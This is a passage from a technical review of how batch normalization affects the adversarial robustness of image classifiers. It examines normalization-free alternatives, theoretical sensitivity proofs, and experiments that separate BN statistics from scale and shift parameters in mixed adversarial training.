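Wang and colleagues attribute NoFrost's robustness to three properties of the trained network. They measured each on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 26-layer networks. Here $p(x)_i$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$.

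- The decision margin is $p(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} p(x)_i$, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. It is negative when the network is wrong.
- Boundary thickness follows the straight line from an image $x$ to an attacked version $x^*$. It is the length of the part where the original class leads the new class by between 0 and 0.75 in probability. A thin boundary means that the network switches abruptly from one confident answer to another.
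- Smoothness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for $x$ and $x^*$, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. Lower values mean that the attack changed the output less.

| Network | Decision margin | Boundary thickness | Smoothness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, BN | 0.324 | 17.5 | 4.93 |
| Mixed, separate BN | 0.314 | 13.8 | 1.12 |
| NoFrost | 0.470 | 31.5 | 3.00 |

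NoFrost does better than mixed training with BN on all three measures, but the measurements add little to the case for real robustness. The decision margin uses only clean images, and a network that classifies more of them correctly will usually have a higher average margin. NoFrost's clean accuracy was 17 points higher on ImageNet as a whole, which could account for most of the difference. The other two measures depend on the attacked image $x^*$. If masked gradients weaken the attack, it changes the output less and the network looks smoother than it is. Separate BN was the smoothest of the three methods, so smoothness cannot explain why NoFrost had the better combination of clean and robust accuracy.

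### Dynamic Tanh and other recent replacements

Since 2022, research on normalizer-free networks has moved towards transformers, the design behind language models and many newer image classifiers. Transformers normally use layer normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that its inputs and outputs, when plotted against each other, often trace an S-shaped curve like that of the hyperbolic tangent. They replaced the layer with this curve, which they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

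$$\operatorname{DyT}(x) = \tanh(\alpha x).$$

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) multiplies each input by a learned number, α. Small inputs produce nearly proportional outputs, while very large ones produce outputs near 1 or −1. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) points out that α replaces the statistics that layer normalization computes from the network's internal values. Transformers with DyT matched or beat their normalized counterparts in tests on images and language, mostly without new tuning.

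Other S-shaped curves soon followed. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched many candidates and chose $\operatorname{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, where erf is a rescaled version of the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is a learned shift. It outperformed both DyT and layer normalization on tasks including image recognition and DNA modeling. Zaied (2026), in *Geometry, Not Statistics*, used the curve

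$$\phi(x) = \frac{S\,x}{\sqrt{W^2+x^2}},$$

in which the network learns the height $S$ and the width $W$. He applied it to convolutional networks as well as transformers. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, replacing both BN and ReLU with layers built on this curve raised clean accuracy from 80.7% to 83.0%. The network could also train on one image at a time, whereas the BN version did much worse with small batches.

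These results concern accuracy on ordinary data. Nobody appears to have published results on adversarially training a network with DyT or its successors, so their robustness is an open question. The slope of DyT never exceeds α and that of Zaied's curve never exceeds $S/W$, which might help by limiting how much each layer can magnify a perturbation. But this guarantees little in practice, because training can make the limit large and the other layers can also magnify the perturbation.

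The same curves could also mask gradients. Where a curve is nearly flat, almost no gradient passes back through it to the pixels. At $\alpha x = 5$, the slope of DyT is about 0.02% of its maximum. Zaied's curve flattens more slowly, and its slope at $x = 5W$ is still about 0.75% of its maximum. If many values lie in the flat regions, PGD could fail, so a fair test would need to include an attack that uses no gradients.

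## Is the sensitivity built into the normalization operation?

BN could make a network fragile in two ways. The operation itself might enlarge small differences between images, whatever the network learns. Or it might only make fragile solutions easier to find during training, as Benz and colleagues argue in their account of non-robust features. The first problem would call for a different layer, while better training might fix the second. The evidence is mixed. BN can enlarge small differences enormously, and in untrained networks it does so on average. In trained networks, however, the harm does not grow with the number of BN layers, and it depends heavily on how the network is trained.

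### Exploding gradients in untrained networks

In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Yang, Pennington and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights. They assumed infinitely wide layers, so that sums over many random units settle to averages they could calculate. According to Galloway and colleagues' summary of the result, stacking many BN layers makes the gradient grow exponentially with depth, whatever the activation function.

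A rough calculation for ReLU shows why. Suppose BN has given the inputs of a ReLU a variance of 1. The outputs then have a variance of about 0.34, so the next BN layer scales them up to restore a variance of 1, which multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.34. The ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, which halves the squared gradient on average. The size of the weights cancels out because BN undoes it. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by

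$$\frac{0.5}{0.34} \approx 1.47,$$

and the length of the gradient by about 1.21. Over 50 layers, that is a factor of about 14,000.

Without BN, suitable starting weights keep this factor at 1. BN raises it by subtracting the mean, which is the part of the signal that all images share, and then enlarging the remaining differences between images. This helps an untrained network tell images apart, but it also pushes apart two images that differ only by a small perturbation. The calculation treats the mean and variance as constants, so it applies to running statistics as well as to large batches.

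The result applies to the initial weights, which training then changes. It also seems to conflict with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that BN makes the loss smoother. Galloway and colleagues reconcile the two by depth, since fairly shallow BN networks show the smoothing while very deep ones can't be trained. But exploding gradients can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because a single BN layer was enough to make their small MNIST network much easier to fool.

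To illustrate their claim that BN blurs the distances between inputs, Galloway and colleagues passed two batches of points from two concentric circles through an untrained network with BN but no activation functions. Points from the two circles had mixed together by layer 14, while a network without BN kept them apart at any depth. But without activation functions, every point in a batch is stretched and shifted in the same way, so the inner circle stays inside the outer one. The mixing must come from the two batches' different statistics, and a deployed network uses the same statistics for every input. When they trained networks on the circles and added noise, accuracy was only slightly lower with BN (94.8%) than without it (96.1%).

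### Depth and batch size

If each BN layer enlarges perturbations, deeper BN networks should be easier to fool. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to 60 layers on MNIST and attacked them with a multi-step gradient attack. Networks with BN could not be trained beyond a certain depth. This limit rose with the batch size, then leveled off at around 40 layers, as Yang and colleagues' theory predicts.

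In BN networks of up to 25 layers, which trained well, robustness fell as batch size increased. Networks without BN showed no such pattern. However, the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and the number of epochs was fixed, so larger batches also meant fewer and larger training steps. The experiment suggests that BN networks are sensitive to this combination, but it does not show whether the batch statistics or the training steps reduced robustness.

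The evidence on depth is weaker. Galloway and colleagues report in their main text that robustness increased with depth in networks without BN, but in their appendix they report little or no relationship. Their results for image classifiers also do not fit the idea that sensitivity grows with depth. On SVHN, an 8-layer VGG with BN had 10% accuracy under PGD, while versions with 11 to 19 layers had between 19% and 24%. On ImageNet, BN reduced robust accuracy slightly less with 19 layers than with 11. If every layer multiplied the sensitivity of a trained network, the reduction should have been larger with 19 layers.

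### Weight decay and image size

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases With Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) predicted that networks become easier to fool roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels in the image. Galloway and colleagues suspected that BN was partly responsible for this link and tested whether weight decay could remove it.

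Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. Its effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score for an image $x$ is

$$w\cdot x + b = \lVert w\rVert\, d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Training can lower the loss by moving the boundary away from the images or simply by making $\lVert w\rVert$ larger, which changes no decisions and adds no robustness. Weight decay makes the second option costly, so training has to increase the distances.

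Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112 by repeating pixels. Doubling the width cut a linear classifier's accuracy under a single-step attack from 53.9% to about 18%. Weight decay restored this accuracy to about 53% and worked equally well at the largest size. Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

They then trained a two-hidden-layer network with and without one BN layer. The attack took 100 steps and used the same per-pixel budget at every size.

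| Image width | Weight decay | Clean, no BN | Clean, BN | Attacked, no BN | Attacked, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | 97.95% | 97.88% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 | none | 98.19% | 98.22% | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 84 | none | 98.27% | 98.28% | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 56 | yes | 97.62% | 96.23% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | yes | 96.99% | 93.30% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Galloway and colleagues conclude that replacing BN with weight decay removes the link between image size and vulnerability. Their figures suggest that this is mainly due to adding weight decay, not removing BN. Robust accuracy fell as images grew in networks trained without weight decay, even the one with no BN. Adding weight decay made robust accuracy almost the same at both image sizes, with or without BN. BN still lowered robust accuracy in every comparison.

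BN also weakens the effect of weight decay. Doubling the weights just before a BN layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer divides by a standard deviation that has also doubled. A penalty on those weights therefore does not limit how strongly the network responds to its input. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that networks with BN need less regularization of other kinds. At width 56, taking that advice to the extreme by adding BN and dropping weight decay would reduce accuracy under attack from 87.9% to 8.6%. Some of BN's apparent harm in practice may come from the weaker weight decay that accompanies it.

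### Other differences between the compared networks

Adding BN changes which learning rates work, so a fair comparison would tune the rate for each network. Raising the rate for the BN networks did not close the gap that Galloway and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. BN also does not always favor higher rates. On the concentric circles, a network with BN failed to train at a rate of 0.01, while the same network without BN trained well at rates up to 0.1.

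Networks without BN depend more on their starting weights. One of ten training runs of the 13-layer VGG without BN learned nothing, and Galloway and colleagues reported the first three successful runs. Their ImageNet networks came from a public library that gave no training settings, so nobody can check whether the networks with and without BN received the same learning rate and weight decay. Galloway and colleagues take the consistent results as a sign that the settings do not matter much.

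These differences make the size of BN's effect uncertain. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap appeared on every dataset, including the MNIST pair with equal clean accuracy.

Adversarial training gives the clearest evidence that the fragility is not inevitable. Sridhar and colleagues found that BN made networks more robust under pure adversarial training. BN uses the same formula in standard training, so the formula alone does not determine how robust the trained network is.

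### A proof of exponential sensitivity

Soleymani and colleagues approached the question mathematically, asking how sensitive a BN network can be in the worst case. Their network takes a whole batch as its input, written as a matrix $X$ with one row per image and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies the matrix by weights $W_\ell$ and then divides every column by its length:

$$X^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{BN}\!\big(X^{(\ell-1)}W_\ell\big), \qquad \operatorname{BN}(X)_{ij} = \frac{X_{ij}}{\lVert X_{:j}\rVert}.$$

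This version leaves out the mean, the scale and shift, the constant κ and the activation function. An appendix extends the results to networks that subtract the mean and use ReLU. The ReLU version sets every shift to 2, which makes all the values positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

The main theorem concerns batches of $k$ images with $k$ features each. For any number of layers $m$, there are weights for which the network $F_m$ satisfies

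$$\sup_{X\neq Y}\frac{\lVert F_m(X)-F_m(Y)\rVert}{\lVert X-Y\rVert} \;\ge\; C e^{\gamma m},$$

where $C$ and γ are positive and do not depend on $m$. The left side is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The weights are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. All of the growth must therefore come from the normalization.

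The proof follows two almost identical batches. One is rank-deficient, meaning that at least one image is a weighted sum of the others, and the other is barely full-rank. Here is one layer's effect on two such batches, each with two images and two features, when the weights rotate by 40 degrees.

| Stage | Rank-deficient batch | Nearly rank-deficient batch | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
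| Input | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (0.01, −0.01) | 0.014 |
| After rotation | (1.409, 0.123) and (0, 0) | (1.409, 0.123) and (0.001, −0.014) | 0.014 |
| After normalization | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1.00, 0.99) and (0.00, −0.11) | 0.114 |

The rotation leaves the second feature with small values in both batches. Normalization scales that feature up about eightfold, which also enlarges the difference between the batches.

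The general proof repeats this step:

1. Measure how evenly a normalized batch spreads over its $k$ directions by $I(X)=\det(X^\top X)^{1/k}$. This is 1 if the columns are perpendicular and 0 if the batch is rank-deficient.
2. As long as $I$ is below a chosen limit, some orthogonal matrix raises it by at least a fixed factor $r>1$. This follows from a theorem by Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, which shows that a random orthogonal matrix raises $I$ on average.
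3. Choose such a matrix at every layer. After $m$ layers, a batch that began with $I$ as low as about $r^{-m}$ is well spread out.
4. Send the rank-deficient batch through the same layers. Multiplying by weights and rescaling columns cannot raise its rank, so it stays rank-deficient.
5. A well-spread batch is always at least some fixed distance from every rank-deficient one. The two outputs are therefore far apart, although the inputs were exponentially close.

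The simplified network leaves out κ, so a single layer can divide by a length arbitrarily close to zero and enlarge a difference without limit. In practice, with κ at a common default of 0.00001 and a scale of 1, one layer can enlarge a difference by at most about 316 times. These factors can still multiply from layer to layer, and Soleymani and colleagues note that their conclusion holds with such a constant included.

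A second theorem shows that this separation can cause a misclassification. Soleymani and colleagues add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. It classifies the rank-deficient batch correctly and by a clear margin, but an exponentially small perturbation changes the answer. However, the classifier gives one label to the whole batch rather than one to each image.

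### How far the proof reaches

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Soleymani and colleagues checked it numerically with two features, choosing each rotation to spread the batch as evenly as possible. Sensitivity grew exponentially with depth for the specially built pair of inputs but stayed almost flat for randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs, even at the 95th percentile. The flat result is only partly reassuring, because an attacker looks for directions with high sensitivity rather than picking them at random. Meterez and colleagues had shown that gradients need not explode in BN networks without activation functions if the input batch is suitably far from rank-deficient.

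The theorem also compares two batches, each normalized with its own statistics, which happens only during training. A deployed network uses fixed running statistics.

Some of the danger remains even so. Suppose the stored statistics in the example came from the nearly rank-deficient batch. The deployed layer would then multiply the second feature of every image, and any perturbation of it, by about 8. The same problem affects the whole stack, because fixing the multipliers turns the simplified network into a single matrix, and any matrix that spreads out a nearly rank-deficient batch must stretch some direction by a large factor. BN gives the largest multipliers to features that hardly vary in the training data, and an attacker can exploit this. Researchers have to measure how many such features a trained network contains and how strongly later layers respond to them.

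### The rank of a batch and the rank of an image

Soleymani and colleagues tested their explanation with noise experiments. Their theorem is about the rank of a matrix whose rows are separate images, but the experiments use the rank of a single image, treated as a matrix of pixels. Most images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 are close to low-rank in this second sense, since a few simple patterns account for most of their pixel values. Soleymani and colleagues reason that pixel noise makes the image full-rank and that BN should then amplify the change.

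No theorem connects the rank of a single picture to the rank of a batch. A fully connected network receives each picture as one row of numbers, so the picture's rank does not affect the batch's. A link is more plausible in a convolutional layer, because BN averages over positions as well as images, and each position covers a small patch of the picture. The relevant matrix would have one row per patch. Soleymani and colleagues mention patches, but they measured the rank of whole pictures.

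They added four kinds of random noise to the inputs of a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and of small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST:

- independent noise at every pixel, which raises the rank;
- noise that only changes the strength of the patterns already in the picture (its singular values), so that no new patterns appear;
- one random offset for each row;
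- one random offset for each column.

All four kinds of noise had the same overall size before the software clipped pixel values to the valid range. Changing the strength of existing patterns did the least harm to accuracy and confidence, as the theory predicts. But row and column offsets were also harmful, although they often left the picture's rank about the same or lowered it. A rise in rank therefore does not separate harmful noise from harmless noise. Soleymani and colleagues describe the harmful kinds more broadly, as noise that moves a picture away from its existing patterns. Such noise might do more harm to any image classifier, with or without BN.

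Only the small networks had counterparts without BN. The BN versions often stayed accurate under slight noise, then lost accuracy abruptly as the noise grew, while the versions without BN usually declined more gradually. The contrast was clearest on MNIST. This agrees with Galloway and colleagues' finding that BN networks tolerate noise less well. However, the noise was random, so the experiment does not measure resistance to an attacker.

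### Clipping the layer's amplification

If large multipliers cause harm, limiting them should help. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. For a deployed BN layer, this is the largest multiplier $|a|$ among its channels. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) limited the spectral norms of a network's layers during training. The thesis builds on *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, so the two are not independent evidence.

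Limiting the norm of only the convolutional layers did not work well. In a small MNIST network, the BN layer's norm grew as the limit on the convolution tightened. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, some convolutions limited to a norm of 1 still had a much larger norm when combined with the BN layer that followed. Removing the BN layers made the limit far more effective.

| 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
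|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, BN | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Limited convolutions, BN | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Limited convolutions, no BN | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error. Like PGD, it follows gradients, so gradient masking could affect both columns. The comparison also lacks a network with neither BN nor a limit, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing BN alone. Removing BN isn't always possible, since a larger network called DLA failed to train without it, with or without limits.

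Another option is to keep the BN layers and limit their norms as well as those of the convolutions. Capping each BN layer's norm at 1 constrained the network too much. Combined with four earlier methods for limiting convolutions, this cap left clean accuracy between 27% and 86%, and PGD accuracy was lower than the original network's. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny instead limited each convolution and its BN layer as a pair, which let the BN layer's norm reach about ten times the target while the pair's norm approached 1. He reports much better clean accuracy than when BN was limited separately, and more robustness than when BN was ignored. This fits the view that how much the combined layers amplify their input matters more than whether BN is present.

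### James–Stein batch normalization

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, kept BN but changed how it estimates the mean and variance. They borrowed a classical result from statistics: when estimating many averages at once, pulling all the estimates toward a common point can reduce the total error. Their layer shrinks the channel means toward zero and replaces each variance with

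$$\sigma^2_{\text{JS}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2 + cV, \qquad 0 \le c \le \frac{4n(p-1)}{(n+1)\big((n-1)p+2\big)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of values per channel, $p$ is the number of channels and $V$ is the geometric mean of the channels' variances. Ivolgina and colleagues argue that the new variance is always larger, which makes the layer's multiplier smaller and the network smoother.

The formula does not fully support this. The variance falls slightly in any channel where it is more than about four times $V$, and the change is tiny in most channels. With 64 images, 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, $c$ is at most 0.00006, so the variance of a typical channel changes by less than 0.01%. Only channels with very low variance are affected much. If a channel's variance is 0.0001 times $V$, its multiplier drops by about a fifth. The correction therefore works like a larger κ, which could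 help with the kind of amplification Soleymani and colleagues describe.

Ivolgina and colleagues trained a 9-layer residual network in the standard way on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, then attacked it with a per-pixel budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Layer | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN | 79.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Corrected mean only | 78.7% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
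| Corrected mean and variance | 80.9% | 42.7% | 27.5% |

The gains look large, but smoothness cannot explain most of them. Correcting the mean alone produced more than two thirds of the improvement, and the mean affects a deployed BN layer's offset but not its multiplier.

The PGD test was also weak because its five steps of 1/255 could move a pixel by at most 5/255, less than the budget. The undefended networks in other studies had almost no accuracy left at a budget of 8/255, so gradient masking is a likely reason for the high figures. Ivolgina and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. Gradient masking cannot explain the benefit they found under random noise, however. At their lowest noise level, accuracy was 60.7% with both corrections and 29.8% with ordinary BN.

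Their theory does not close the gap. It treats an attack as random, zero-mean noise independent of the image, whereas a real attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the network. The proof for the mean also reverses an inequality by assuming that the average of $1/U$ is at most 1 divided by the average of $U$. If $U$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of $1/U$ is 2/3, while 1 divided by the average of $U$ is 1/2.

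A second experiment used a PGD attack whose five steps together could reach the full budget. The models labeled every pixel in photographs of city streets and were scored from 0 to 100 on how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. At a budget of 0.03 and a batch size of 8, the score under attack rose from 1.8 with ordinary BN to 10.4 with both corrections, compared with about 68 on clean photographs.

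## Separate statistics or separate scale and shift parameters?

Separate BN gives clean and adversarial images their own statistics (means and variances) and their own scale and shift parameters. Xie and Yuille credited the separate statistics for the gain in robustness, but they always duplicated both, so the gain could equally have come from the scales and shifts. Later experiments duplicated each on its own. Separate parameters restored nearly all the lost robustness, while separate statistics restored most of it at a small perturbation budget but less than half at a large one.

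### Why separate parameters can be enough

In the earlier example, one channel held the clean values 0, 0, 4, 4 and the adversarial values 2, 2, 10, 10. Normalizing each group with its own statistics turned both into −1, −1, 1, 1. Pooled statistics, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 14, can produce the same result if each group has its own scale and shift. The clean values need a scale of 1.871 and a shift of 1, and the adversarial values need a scale of 0.935 and a shift of −0.5.

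| Group | Value | Normalized with pooled statistics | After the scale | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | −1.069 | −2 | −1 |
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 2 | −0.535 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 1.604 | 1.5 | 1 |

The same correction works for any values. Suppose separate BN normalizes group $g$ with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$, then applies the scale $\gamma_g$ and shift $\beta_g$. A layer with the pooled mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the same output if it uses

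$$\gamma'_g = \gamma_g\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_g}, \qquad \beta'_g = \beta_g + \gamma_g\,\frac{\mu-\mu_g}{\sigma_g} .$$

For the clean values, $\sigma$ is 3.742 and $\sigma_g$ is 2, so the scale is 3.742/2 = 1.871 and the shift is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Once the first BN layer's output matches that of the network with separate BN, the next layer receives the same input in both networks, so the correction also works there and at each later layer. A deployed network with pooled statistics and separate parameters can therefore compute anything that a network with separate BN can.

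Separate statistics with shared parameters are more limited than separate parameters. If BN normalizes clean and adversarial images separately and then applies one scale γ and one shift β, both groups leave the layer with mean β and standard deviation |γ|. Separate parameters allow these to differ. For example, if a channel carries a non-robust feature, training can set the channel's scale to zero for adversarial images, which switches the feature off, and keep it at 1 for clean images.

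This algebra treats the statistics as constants, as they are in a deployed network. During training they change with every batch and with the weights, so two networks that could compute the same function may still learn different ones. The formula shows that separate scale and shift parameters can be enough, but not that training will find the right values.

### Separate parameters on ImageNet

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* tests this with mixed adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 4. With one set of BN layers, accuracy under 40-step PGD soon fell to almost zero, while separate BN kept it above 34%. The researchers then used a single set of statistics but separate scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, and this network matched separate BN on both clean and robust accuracy. Separate scales and shifts also brought networks with layer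 or group normalization up to the same robust accuracy, although those layers have no batch statistics to separate.

The use of running statistics weakens the BN result as a test of the two-domain hypothesis. The network with separate parameters always normalized adversarial images with the accumulated running statistics, never with those of the current batch. If only clean batches updated the running averages, the network never used the mixed statistics that Xie and Yuille blame. The experiment shows that one set of statistics can serve both kinds of image, but not necessarily that statistics computed from a mixture of the two can.

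The same paper then tests how few separate parameters a network needs. It uses an adapter, a small group of parameters reserved for one kind of input while the rest of the network is shared by all inputs. The test network was ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that is the same for every image. Attention layers then update each token using information from the others. In this version, the final classifier averages only the patch tokens, so the classification token can influence the label only through attention.

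Standard training gave this transformer 82.64% clean accuracy. Pure adversarial training gave 76.88% clean and 56.19% robust accuracy. Mixed training with every parameter shared gave 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. The researchers then duplicated one part of the network at a time, using one copy for clean images and the other for adversarial images.

| Duplicated part | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy, clean copy | Clean accuracy, adversarial copy | Robust accuracy, adversarial copy |
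|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that turns patches into tokens | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |
| Position information | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| All normalization scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The four versions perform almost identically, although the largest has 770 times as many extra parameters as the smallest. With the clean copy in place, robust accuracy was at most 0.02%, so changing 768 numbers out of 86 million turns a fairly robust network into one with almost no robustness. A vision transformer uses layer normalization, which normalizes each image separately, so the second classification token cannot be correcting batch statistics. The token also isn't part of a normalization layer.

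Separate parameters do not make up for a weak training attack. The researchers trained these networks against two-step PGD. When they used either of two single-step attacks instead, robust accuracy was zero even with two classification tokens, and clean accuracy fell to about 81%. Five steps gave only slightly more robustness than two (50.27%).

Mixed training also remained less robust than pure adversarial training. Reducing the weight of clean images in the loss from 0.5 to 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 49.87% to 52.19%. Under a stronger test that combined AutoAttack with another attack, this network's robust accuracy was 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for pure adversarial training. Both lost only two or three points in the stronger test, so gradient masking has little effect on these results. The paper does not explain why so few parameters make such a difference.

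### Separating one half at a time on CIFAR-10

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* provides the fuller test, because it separates the statistics alone as well as the parameters alone. In the network with separate parameters, BN used the pooled statistics of clean and adversarial images, which avoids the uncertainty in the ResNet-50 experiment. All the networks had 18-layer residual architectures and were trained on CIFAR-10. If a network has two sets of statistics or parameters, the table gives results for each set.

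| What is separate | Set used in the test | Clean, budget 8 | AutoAttack, budget 8 | Clean, budget 16 | AutoAttack, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| Statistics | adversarial | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| Statistics | clean | 89.2% | 43.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Parameters | adversarial | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Parameters | clean | 94.7% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
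| Both | adversarial | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| Both | clean | 94.9% | 0.1% | 94.2% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 8, separating either the statistics or the scale and shift parameters restored most of the lost robustness. At a budget of 16, separate parameters did as well as full separate BN, while separate statistics reached less than half its robust accuracy. The 0.3-point gap between separate parameters and full separate BN is not meaningful, since the paper elsewhere reports 22.5% for full separate BN. Xie and Yuille were therefore right that separate statistics can help, but wrong to treat them as the essential part.

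Separating the parameters and separating the statistics also produce different kinds of network. With separate parameters, the clean set gives a network much like one from standard training, accurate but with no robustness, and the adversarial set gives a robust one. With separate statistics at a budget of 8, both sets give a robust network, and switching between them changes clean accuracy by less than four points. The clean set in this case is 6.4 points more accurate on clean images than full separate BN with its adversarial set, and only 3.2 points less robust, which would be the better tradeoff for many uses. This advantage disappears at a budget of 16, where the clean set has no robustness.

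### Training with the other group's statistics

If BN fails in mixed training because its statistics do not suit the images, then using entirely the wrong statistics should be worse still. The same paper tested this first by training a network only on adversarial images while BN normalized them with the mean and variance of clean images. The clean images passed through the network only to supply these statistics. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was about the same as in ordinary pure adversarial training.

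The second experiment used mixed training with two sets of BN layers, at a budget of 16, but swapped their statistics. BN normalized adversarial images with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial statistics. Clean accuracy was 59.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 61.8% and 22.5% for ordinary separate BN.

The formula above helps explain this. A network can undo the effect of any fixed mean and variance by adjusting its scale and shift, provided it uses the same kind of statistics in training and testing. Mismatched statistics are therefore not harmful in themselves. The crossed network in the first experiment had only one kind of image to classify, and the one in the second still had two sets of BN layers. Mixed training with ordinary BN does collapse, and there a single set of BN layers has to handle both kinds of image.

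### How far apart are the two groups?

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* reports that clean and adversarial images have nearly the same statistics when they pass through the same scale and shift parameters. The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the values in one distribution must move to match the other.

The trained networks were robust only when they used the adversarial scale and shift parameters. With the clean parameters, accuracy under AutoAttack never exceeded 0.1%, whichever statistics the network used. With the adversarial parameters and a budget of 8, accuracy was 46.2% with the adversarial statistics and 46.6% with statistics recomputed by passing clean images through the network. It fell to 9.2% with the stored clean statistics, which do not fit the adversarial parameters because they describe values that the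 clean parameters had rescaled in earlier layers. At a budget of 16, the corresponding figures were 22.5%, 24.4% and 9.8%.

The statistics therefore have to fit the parameters, but they do not have to come from adversarial images. This makes it hard to argue that clean and adversarial images are two domains with very different statistics, at least on CIFAR-10.

### Two domains or two tasks?

The paper instead proposes a two-task hypothesis, in which mixed training requires a network both to classify clean images as accurately as possible and to withstand attack. These goals conflict, so the network needs some parameters for each. If this is right, the separate parameters could be anywhere in the network. To test this, the researchers shared every BN layer, including its statistics, and duplicated only the final linear classifier. At a budget of 16, the adversarial classifier had 60.7% clean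 accuracy and 16.5% under AutoAttack, while the clean classifier had 91.4% and 1.3%. The adversarial classifier was less robust than with separate BN (22.5%) but far more robust than with everything shared (0.5%).

The success of separate parameters does not by itself favor this account over the two-domain hypothesis. As the example with eight values shows, a separate scale and shift can correct the very mismatch that Xie and Yuille describe, so they would also help if clean and adversarial images did need different normalization. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires cases where the extra parameters cannot correct the statistics, or where correcting the statistics is not enough.

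There are several such cases. A second final classifier restores much of the robustness even though every BN layer stays mixed. A second classification token works in a transformer that has no batch statistics. Separate statistics remove the mismatch completely, but at a budget of 16 they recover less than half of the robustness that separate BN recovers. Penalizing the network for giving an image and its attacked version different outputs also restored robustness on CIFAR-10 with a single set of BN layers. The two-task hypothesis accounts for this too, because the penalty pushes the two tasks toward a common solution.

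The two-task hypothesis is less precise than the one it replaces. It does not predict how many separate parameters a network needs or why 768 are enough. It also doesn't explain why separate statistics alone worked so well at a budget of 8, since the two tasks still shared every learned parameter. None of these studies tested separate statistics and separate scale and shift parameters independently in Xie and Yuille's original setting, ImageNet with a budget of 16. Their ImageNet experiments used a budget of 4, and the rest used CIFAR-10.

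### Mixing different kinds of augmentation

In a related experiment, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, used separate BN layers for two kinds of data augmentation (altering training images so that the network sees more variety). Simple augmentation crops or flips an image. Complex augmentation also changes features such as color, contrast and sharpness, and had usually lowered robust accuracy in adversarial training. They wanted to use this stronger augmentation, so they trained on both kinds. Within each kind, clean images and their attacked versions shared the same BN layers.

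They then separated only the statistics or only the scale and shift parameters in a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8. They tested with GAMA, a gradient attack whose results were within about half a point of AutoAttack's.

| Separate for simple and complex augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.08% | 53.86% |
| Statistics | 88.61% | 56.91% |
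| Parameters | 88.86% | 57.01% |
| Both | 88.90% | 57.22% |

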